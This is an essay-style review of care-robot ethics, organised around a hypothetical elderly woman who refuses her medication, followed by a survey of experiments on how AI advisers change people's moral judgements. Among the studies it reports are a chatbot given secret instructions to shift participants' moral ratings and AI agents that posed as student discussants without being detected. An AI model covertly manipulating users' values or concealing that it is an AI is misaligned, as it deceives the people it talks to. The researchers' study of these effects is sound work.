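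One early program they cite comes close to Ada's case. It was about Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop the treatment others had imposed on him. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time it asked the user whether to grant his request, then presented information that might make her reconsider.

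The user of that program was thinking about what other people should do. In Ada's kitchen, Ada has to decide whether to take the tablet and whom to tell, and Socratic questions may help her. But the robot also has to decide whether to keep her secret, and it can't get rid of that decision by asking her good questions. Questions may also miss the real obstacle, if Ada knows perfectly well that she ought to ring her daughter and dreads doing it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that artificial advisers improve people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, and not by merely telling them how to act. (The next section describes experiments on whether people who talk to such machines reason better or just come to depend on them.)

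Volkman and Gabriels find Lara and Deckers's assistant too neutral. They object that the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They would offer the user several machines, each trained in one tradition and arguing from it, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius. The machines would debate with the user and one another. The transcript would resemble a book that keeps growing, with the user as co-author and final editor. One machine might ask Ada which of her worries are within her control, while another asks what she and her daughter owe each other. Volkman and Gabriels insist that these machines are tools, not genuine mentors, and accept that a debate may end in *aporia*, or puzzlement without an answer.

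If the debate ends in puzzlement at eight in the morning, the robot keeps quiet by default. That ending is fine for a philosophy seminar, and Ada might enjoy such a debate on a long afternoon. Russo and colleagues also found that language models draw on a much narrower range of values than people do, so if one model plays both Epictetus and Confucius, the two may agree more than they should.

In *A moral companion*, Wilks starts from the view that people's actions are often as opaque as a neural network's, even to the people themselves. He proposes an explanatory orthosis (in medicine, an orthosis is a device that supports part of the body without replacing it). It would take the form of a Companion, a program that talks with its owner for years, learns her history and habits, and helps her see why she acted as she did. Ada's Companion might remind her that she also stopped taking tablets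 in the month her husband died.

Such a program would hold many secrets, which makes it more urgent to decide whom it may share them with. Its explanations could also be plausible but false. Wilks compares them to courts' explanations of crimes, which society could hardly do without even if they are in some sense fictions. His Companion only explains decisions, so it wouldn't settle what the robot should do about the tablet.

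### Learning from life with robots

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, are more interested in what people could learn from living with robots. They begin with an objection from Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and elderly people respond to sociable robots. Turkle regards the robots as a kind of cheating because they invite affection they cannot return. Damiano and Dumouchel reply that treating a thing as if it had a mind is mainly a way of interacting with it and doesn't require a false belief. A friend who lends you a jigsaw and warns that it is "a bit temperamental" doesn't think it has moods. They add that calling every sociable robot a fraud ignores the difference between one that helps autistic children develop social skills and a sex robot with a "rape option".

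They call their alternative *synthetic ethics*, a name also used in their earlier work, including their book *Living with Robots*. Researchers would put people and robots together in experiments, study the resulting behaviour from an ethical point of view, and revise the robots based on what they learned, rather than simply apply rules fixed beforehand. The goals are self-knowledge and moral growth. Ada's clinic might test robots that ask before they report a refusal, and see whether residents then talk to their families more or less. Damiano and Dumouchel want robots that strengthen relationships between people, so they would presumably hope that residents talk to their families more.

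They describe the robots as "research instruments and co-objects of exploration", so the people do the exploring and the robots are part of what they explore. The experiments also can't provide a standard for judging their own results. If residents became more comfortable lying to their children, someone would have to decide whether that was moral growth.

Sedlakova (2026) recognises this problem in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, noting that even if studies showed that lying pays off, it would still not be ethically good. On her relational account, ethical significance arises in particular interactions rather than from the robot's own properties, and she denies that AI is a moral agent. She argues that designers should start from one specific use, identify the norms of that practice, such as trust and honesty in psychotherapy, and ask whether the system supports or hinders them.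 Ada's clinic would have to bring together engineers, ethicists, nurses and residents before a robot entered anyone's kitchen. The joint inquiry Sedlakova describes is between disciplines that treat their disagreements as a starting point, not between people and robots.

Even among these writers, few defend a full partnership between person and robot. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) considers whether a user might feel that she and the machine belong to one community of inquirers, and concludes that such bonds would hardly exist. He thinks she could still value its help as people value the care of a midwife, to whom Socrates compared himself.

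### A conversation about the tablet

Suppose Ada's robot works this way. When she refuses the tablet and asks it not to tell her daughter, the robot asks if she would mind saying why. Ada says the tablets have made her dizzy since Monday and she nearly fell by the sink. "You want this kept private, and it's your health," the robot says. "But going without the tablet could make you ill, and someone should look into the dizziness. Is there anyone I may tell?"

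Ada says the robot can tell the doctor but not her daughter, who would only start talking about care homes again. The robot offers to write to the doctor at once and say nothing to her daughter. It adds that if Ada falls, or misses a second dose before the doctor replies, it will call the nurse, and her daughter might then find out. "You tell me before you ring anyone," says Ada. The robot agrees to do so unless she is unable to answer.

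This seems better than reporting her or keeping quiet. It respects her wish about her daughter, alerts someone who can treat the dizziness, and lets her know what will happen next. But a program still had to make several decisions.

| Point in the conversation | What the program has to decide |
|---|---|
| Ada refuses | Whether to ask why, since a robot that queries every missed vitamin is a nuisance |
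| She mentions dizziness | Whether to treat it as a good reason, a symptom or an emergency |
| The robot states the concerns | Which ones to mention, in what order and how forcefully |
| She agrees to tell the doctor | Whether she is lucid enough for her agreement to count |
| The robot proposes a limit | How long she can safely go without this medicine |
| Later that day | Whether she has reached the limit, and whether a mumble means that she can't answer |

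Ada's doctor could decide how long it is safe to wait, much as EthEl's overseer enters how quickly a missed dose does harm. It is harder to delegate the choice of which concerns the robot should consider. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, list autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness among the values that these robots should reflect. The robot mentioned privacy and safety, but Ada cares most about staying in her own house, which came up only because she raised it. A conversation can therefore reveal a concern that the designer left out, if the robot listens for it.

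Ada could also settle some of these points herself on a calmer day. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) designed privacy-conscious social robots together with older adults, and her clinic could do the same with its residents. The rules would have to name people, because a robot that mediates between them may have to decide whether to tell one specific person about another. *What should a robot disclose about me?* notes this difference from earlier privacy research, which dealt with collecting data, storing it securely and disclosing it to abstract third parties.

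The robot in the kitchen also talked as if it worked for Ada. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot acts for the person in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the larger community. If Ada's daughter pays for the robot and receives a weekly report, the robot should have told Ada this before asking her to explain herself. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot may sometimes have to withdraw from a one-to-one exchange so that people can represent their own interests. Ada's robot might help most by asking whether she would like to ring her daughter.

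### Did they do anything together?

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives reasons to doubt that people and robots could explore ethics together. In his account, two agents act jointly if each intentionally does a part, each does it only because the other is doing theirs, both aim at the same end, and both know all this. Two men lifting a piano onto a truck are acting jointly, but two soldiers who happen to fire at the same drone are not, even though they want the same result, because either could destroy it alone and neither's aim depends on the other's.

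A robot could replace one or both of the men loading a piano onto a truck, and the piano would still get loaded. Miller calls what robots do in such cases a *joint doing*. A man has a goal and beliefs about his partner, while a robot has a function that somebody programmed into it.

Miller's point about ends matters more for moral inquiry. A shared end is often vague, and people have to keep specifying it as circumstances change. In 1945 President Truman and others had to decide what winning the war would consist of, and whether it would include dropping atomic bombs. "Looking after Ada" is also vague, since it could mean making sure she takes her tablets or helping her stay in her own house, and the conversation in the kitchen was partly about which it meant. According to Miller, robots can help determine such ends only as instruments, because they do not choose their ultimate ends or care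 about anything or anyone.

Miller limits these claims to existing robots. Even if he is right about them, most of the proposal still holds, because instruments can contribute a lot to an inquiry. A blood-pressure monitor can change a doctor's mind without sharing the doctor's aims, and a robot can change Ada's by asking a question nobody else thought of. Miller's argument rules out only a robot that helps to decide, in its own right, what the inquiry is for. The proposal doesn't call for such a robot, since it leaves the judgement and the responsibility to people.

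But Ada may not notice the difference. *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* describes how people attribute knowledge, character and attitudes to robots, and sometimes cooperate with them as they would with a person. She might mistake a setting in a program for a friend's word about her daughter.

### A partner with nothing to lose

One might doubt that anyone can explore a serious moral question with the robot, because it risks nothing by breaking a promise. A nurse who promised Ada to keep a secret until Thursday and then told it early would risk losing Ada's friendship, and perhaps her own job.

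*Prudential reasons for designing entitled chatbots* makes the related argument that conversation with a machine can make people more virtuous only if the machine has genuine normative powers over them, which roughly means that it can place them under obligations. An endlessly agreeable servant has no such powers. The argument is partly right, because Ada would have gained little from a robot that accepted whatever she proposed. But a designer can program a machine to resist even if it has nothing to lose, as Ada's robot did when it insisted on calling the nurse after a second missed dose.

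A stake adds a reason to trust the agreement. The robot is poorly suited to keeping promises, because an overnight software update could make it report every refusal. The clinic can take responsibility for its robots' promises if it knows what they are. A named nurse who answers for the robot's other decisions could also answer to Ada if it breaks a promise.

Ada may also want an explanation from the robot itself. *Should Care Robots Answer?* distinguishes answerability from accountability, examines how far answerability can apply to care robots, and includes sincerity among its requirements. The robot could give her an accurate account of why it called the nurse, but it is much less clear whether a machine's account can also be sincere.

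A robot's lack of a stake has one advantage. Ada hid her dizziness from her daughter partly because she knew how her daughter would react. Telling a robot may be easier because it won't worry about her.

### When there is no time to talk

Suppose that Ada falls that afternoon and tells the robot not to call anyone. The agreement they made that morning covers this, so the robot tells her that it is going to call the nurse, and then calls. They explored the question when they had time, and reached a rule that the robot can follow in seconds.

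If the robot had arrived only the day before, there would be no agreement. It would have to act on a rule or calculation that somebody else had chosen, as Winfield's robots did when another robot was heading for the hole. Volkman and Gabriels accept that urgency sometimes means trading other values for speed. The robot could explain to Ada afterwards what it did and ask what she would want next time, which might improve later decisions.

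Exploring ethics together also requires a person who is able to take part. If Ada is badly confused, the robot has to detect this before it relies on anything she agrees to. Even when she is lucid, eight in the morning may be a bad time. Lara and Deckers list lack of sleep, time since the last meal, heat and noise among the influences that can impair moral deliberation. They would have the machine monitor the user's body, mental state and surroundings and warn the user about these influences. Ada's robot would then hold even more private information that she might not want her daughter to have.

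### The machine ethics that remains

Cappuccio and colleagues think their approach means the robot doesn't need complex decision-making. That may be true of Kaspar, but a robot that agrees limits with Ada has to make every decision in the table. Lara is more candid about this, classing his assistant, SocrAI, as an artificial moral agent and, in Moor's terms, an explicit ethical agent. SocrAI would judge for itself whether a user's answers meet standards of evidence, clarity and logic. Designers would program these standards in advance, and SocrAI would learn from experience how to apply them.

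Two years earlier, Lara and Deckers had argued that no computer can be an autonomous moral agent. They imagined Geoff, who has always eaten mussels and finds unknown animals on a beach that look just like mussels. Geoff should remain open to new facts, such as the animals communicating with him, whereas a computer would rely on features someone had specified in advance. The two positions are compatible, because an explicit ethical agent can have far less autonomy than Lara and Deckers had in mind. But the example is less convincing now that language models can respond to details nobody listed for them.

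Lara expects SocrAI to be easier to design than a machine that has to do the right thing, because standards of good reasoning seldom conflict, while moral principles often do. He also wants it to remain neutral about substantive values. Both hopes are reasonable for an assistant that only talks, but Ada's robot can also send messages, and keeping quiet would not be neutral.

Shared exploration therefore still requires some machine ethics, but it changes the engineering problem. The designer no longer has to fix in advance how many points a broken confidence is worth in every case. The program has to recognise which refusals deserve a question, judge whether Ada can make an agreement, keep to what they agreed, and call for help in time. Judging her competence is as hard as it was for MedEthEx's users, even though counting missed doses is easy. Sharkey, who would keep robots out of situations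 that demand moral competence, could add that talking Ada through her refusal takes as much social understanding as deciding for her. One clumsy question about care homes might stop her from ever mentioning the dizziness again.

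## What happens when people think through moral questions with a machine?

In the imagined conversation about the tablet, the robot's questions revealed Ada's dizziness and led to an agreement she could accept. Real conversations may go worse, because a machine can also talk people into a bad answer or let them avoid thinking. Researchers have begun to test what happens, mostly with cadets, students and online volunteers who read a machine's words on a screen.

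### Three months with a robot adviser

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets on a strategy course. For three months, 41 of them worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a choice about an imaginary war.

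| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | about 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | about 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | about 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | about 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | about 4 million |

Before any advice, 61% of the cadets chose one of the three compromises, and the median answer was option 2. Each cadet then read a robot or human adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5. Thirty cadets changed their answers: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (48%). The median rose only to option 3. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, which favours option 1. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers, 28 changed them again.

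The nearly equal percentages don't show that robots are as persuasive as people. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points either way. The advice was also the same written text whether it came from a robot or a person, and one cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was. It is also unclear whether the three months mattered, because the study had no group of cadets who had just met their adviser.

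Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with advice. But every cadet received the advice in the same order, and the second recommendation matched what most of them had thought at the start. Cadets returning to their own values would therefore have given much the same answers as cadets following the latest advice. Reversing the order for half the cadets would have helped to separate the two explanations.

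The final answers fit the second explanation at least as well. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer at first, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 ended with a different one, which the researchers describe as a lasting change. But of all 62 cadets, 19 finished closer to option 1 than they had started, and only one finished closer to option 5. So almost everyone who ended with a new answer had moved towards the last advice they read, which they had seen only moments before.

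The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice. Some people change their answers simply because someone asks again, perhaps because they suspect their first answer was wrong. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a design that deals with this problem. Participants respond to 18 dilemmas under the influence of other people, an AI, or an AI that gives its reasoning, and a control group responds without any influence.

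The cadets' written explanations changed along with their answers. After the first recommendation, about a third mentioned protecting civilians, and after the second, more than half did. Hardly any wrote that they were just doing what the adviser recommended. The advice may have drawn their attention to considerations they then weighed for themselves. Or they may have changed their answers first and then borrowed the adviser's reasons, a doubt that also arises about a language model's explanations. Tossell and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the cadets learned anything about morality or just followed an adviser they trusted.

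Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. But as a group, cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers about as often as those with a human one, so scepticism about machines may not protect people from their influence.

### Swayed by either answer

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an older experiment that avoids the problem of order because each person received only one piece of advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were in favour and others against. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans, attributing it either to ChatGPT or to a human-sounding "moral advisor". Each participant then judged one of two trolley cases, either diverting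 the trolley or pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

People who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it, in both dilemmas. In the bridge case, the majority sided with whichever answer they had read. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Even their guesses about what they would have thought without it varied with the advice they had read, so many had apparently mistaken the chatbot's view for their own.

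These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary users. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who barely read the advice were presumably less affected by it. Language models have also changed a lot since 2022, but the finding is mainly about people, and newer models' answers can still change with the wording of a question.

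*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but it had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, whether or not they trusted AI.

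The advice in these experiments was a short text, but a conversation can adapt to the person, and its effects may last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. The participants then discussed four cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the person had given a rating above 5 and for strictness if the rating was below 5. The participants discussed four other cases with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

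Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. The other four cases showed no significant change. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This inference is weak, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing a case and still like it.

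A more serious worry is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time even if nothing happens in between. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. But the neutral chatbot did not discuss morality at all, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the change came from the other chatbot's arguments and how much from spending a few minutes thinking about the case.

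Researchers can at least tell people afterwards what they did, but nobody would do this for Ada if her robot argued her out of keeping a secret. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), older people judged two trolley cases and then read an AI's arguments against the answers they gave. The researchers later explained that they had prepared arguments against both possible answers, and that the AI had not found anyone's judgement incorrect.

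### A question can also weaken a norm

These machines gave advice or argued for a position. Advocates of Socratic machines might reply that theirs would ask questions instead, but a question also conveys something about what the person asking it finds acceptable.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a robot that is ordered to punch "the student" when two students, Alice and Bob, are in the room. Many robots' language software asks for clarification as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any moral check. So the robot asks whether the speaker means Alice or Bob. If the answer is Alice, it refuses because punching her is forbidden, but its question has already implied that it might be willing to punch Bob.

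In experiments that the two researchers and their colleagues published in 2018 and 2019, people who observed exchanges like this became more inclined to think the robot would consider the act permissible. They also came to see the act as more permissible themselves. The robot had never recommended anything and would not have carried out the order.

To solve this, Jackson and Williams have the robot check every possible meaning of the order before it replies. It simulates each one and tests whether carrying it out would require a forbidden action. If several meanings are acceptable, the robot asks which of those the speaker intends. If only one is acceptable, it says it will assume that meaning and goes ahead. If none is, it refuses and explains why. In tests with people, this version largely removed both problems.

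Suppose Ada's daughter tells the robot to slip the tablet into Ada's food. If the robot asks whether she means the soup or the porridge, the daughter may conclude that secretly medicating her mother is acceptable. The improved robot would refuse to use either, but only if somebody had already written a rule against secret medication.

### Discussion instead of advice

Machines might do better if they help people to reason instead of steering them towards an answer. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 217 university students discussed, in groups of three, how to program a self-driving car for an unavoidable crash. The car could protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random so as to treat everyone equally. Thirty-one groups were all human, 29 had a supportive AI as the third member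 that encouraged consensus, and 33 had a contrarian AI that questioned people's ideas. Both AIs ran on GPT-5 and posed as students, and most participants did not detect them.

After ten minutes of text chat, the students answered the question again on their own. During the chat, speakers in groups with the supportive AI gave a reason or a qualification with 86% of their claims on average, compared with 77% in groups with the contrarian AI and 76% in human groups. Groups with either AI also kept more closely to the same moral themes than human groups did, which might mean that they were better focused or that they considered fewer ideas.

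The final choices changed much less. About a fifth of the students changed their answers, and their initial choice was a better predictor of whether they would change than the kind of group they were in. The estimated chance of changing was 17% in human groups, 21% with the supportive AI and 30% with the contrarian one. These differences were not statistically significant, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of 13 percentage points.

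Surprisingly, the supportive AI improved the students' arguments, while the contrarian one, which behaved more like Socrates, did not. People may explain themselves more fully to someone who seems friendly. But the groups with an AI also had two humans instead of three, which may have affected how much each person had to explain. A supportive partner also has a drawback in Ada's kitchen, since it might help her find better reasons for a bad decision.

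The best evidence for machines that ask questions comes from Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that had instructions to stay neutral. It asked about their views, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

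The researchers scored each discussion for qualities such as how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the typical video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. Reflecting alone did not detectably improve discussions compared with watching the video, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions.

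Only groups whose members disagreed at the start benefited from the chatbot, with an advantage of 0.38 over the video groups. By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount, but chatbot users had made more of that change before the discussion began. So the chatbot seems to have improved the arguments without increasing overall persuasion.

One reason for caution is that the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, questioned the participants and scored the discussions, so its scores may favour the style of argument that its questions encourage. Li and colleagues found the scores consistent with those of another Google model and with human checks of 108 messages. Even with this limitation, the experiment suggests a modest use for Ada's robot. It could help her prepare for a conversation with her daughter by asking what she fears her daughter will do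 and how her daughter might see the matter.

### Which manner suits a moral adviser?

If a machine's manner matters, designers need to know which manner to choose. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) instructed five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play four characters. The Socratic character asked probing questions, the "guardian angel" offered comfort, and the rational counsellor analysed drawbacks and principles. The virtue exemplar was supposed to combine all three approaches with good judgement. Each model responded to six moral problems. In one, a friend confesses to a serious offence and begs you to keep it secret.

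Each conversation had three scripted turns, for a total of 360 responses. Coders rated each response from 1 to 7 on six qualities, including support for the user's autonomy, recognition of emotion and willingness to challenge. The researchers multiplied each character's average score by a measure of how even its scores were across the six qualities.

| Character | Average rating | Evenness | Final score |
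|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.95 | 5.36 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 0.82 | 4.86 |
| Socratic | 5.95 | 0.77 | 4.60 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.13 |

The virtue exemplar won only because the scores were multiplied. By average rating, the Socratic character came first and the virtue exemplar third. Rewarding even scores can be defended, since a brilliant questioner who ignores someone's distress could do harm. But the virtue exemplar's instructions were to balance the other three approaches, so its even scores mostly show that the models followed instructions.

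No one seeking advice took part in the experiment. The user's lines were scripted, and the lead researcher was the only rater for 80% of the responses. The scores measure whether the answers look like good moral support to a trained reader. Finding out whether they would help a frightened person decide what to do would require testing them with people in that state.

### When advice teaches and when it replaces judgement

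Even good advice from a machine might over time cause moral deskilling, a loss of moral skill that the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of in 2015. The usual comparison is with satellite navigation, which can weaken people's ability to find their own way, though they may gain a more useful skill, such as using digital devices. Landes and colleagues reject this kind of exchange in ethics because they think moral skill is valuable in itself and that becoming a better cook or driver could not make up for losing it.

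They distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If a friend tells you it is raining, you rely on the friend's word. If the friend points at the window, you see the rain for yourself. Similarly, Ada's robot could tell her that she ought to ring her daughter, or it could remind her how hurt she was when her own sister hid an illness from her. In the second case, Ada has to make the connection herself, and she may recognise the same consideration the next time she wants to hide something.

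Landes and colleagues call the first kind authority machines and the second kind inspiration machines. They give several reasons to prefer inspiration machines. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can deal with new cases, while someone who has only heard that it is wrong may not recognise the next example. An inspiration machine also doesn't need to be an expert, or even to understand what it says, because the user checks the idea herself. They add an argument from the philosopher Iskra Fileva that would apply even if the machine were always right. A community works out its morals together, so people who never use their own judgement leave that work to everyone else.

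Still, relying on authority is sometimes reasonable. A nurse with three emergencies at four in the morning may do better to follow a good adviser and think about the reasons for its advice the next day. A machine's wording also doesn't determine how people use it, since a user can argue with a direct recommendation or take a leading question as an order.

The experiments raise a harder problem for the distinction. Many of Krügel and colleagues' participants apparently mistook a borrowed opinion for their own, so Ada's feeling that she has seen something for herself is poor evidence that she has. A robot that chooses which memories to remind her of could steer her quite firmly while seeming only to help her see for herself.

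A better test is to take the machine away and see how the person handles a new case. None of these experiments did that. The cadets judged the same war all three times, and gave their last two answers just after reading their adviser's recommendation. Teng and colleagues retested people after two weeks, but on the same cases. The students' discussions about the car lasted ten minutes, which is too short to build or lose moral skill. The evidence so far is that machines can change people's answers and enrich their arguments. Neither amounts to better judgement, and the cadet experiment can't show whether those who changed their answers were right to do so.

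To test for deskilling, researchers could have some trainee nurses use a moral adviser for a year while others discuss their cases with a senior colleague. Both groups would then face unfamiliar patients without help, and experienced nurses would judge how well the trainees noticed what mattered, without knowing which group each trainee was in. These judges might disagree about some of the decisions, but they would probably agree that a trainee who never asked Ada why she refused had missed something.

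The experiments also show very little about whether the machine can learn. The cadets' adviser gave scripted recommendations, Wu and colleagues' characters followed fixed instructions, and the chatbot in the policy study was not supposed to have a view. Nobody tested whether the machine's moral answers improved through talking to people, so the partnership some philosophers hope for, in which each side can change the other's mind, remains largely untested.

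### Are two heads better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to choose between fixed options.

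An experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks illustrates the pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of those tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. Leaving the final judgement to a person, as advocates of shared exploration recommend, therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision.

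Newer AI has not removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments in which people used generative AI. People again did better with an AI than without one, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that these experiments may have differed in other ways too.

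These averages don't transfer directly to morally ambivalent cases. Each experiment needed a score for performance, and there is no agreed score for whether Ada should keep her secret. But parts of her problem do have right answers. The robot is more likely to be right about whether the tablet causes dizziness, and Ada about what her daughter will do with the news. If they simply talk everything over, Ada may dismiss the robot's warning about the tablet because she has taken it for years, and accept its confident guess about her daughter, whom it has never met.
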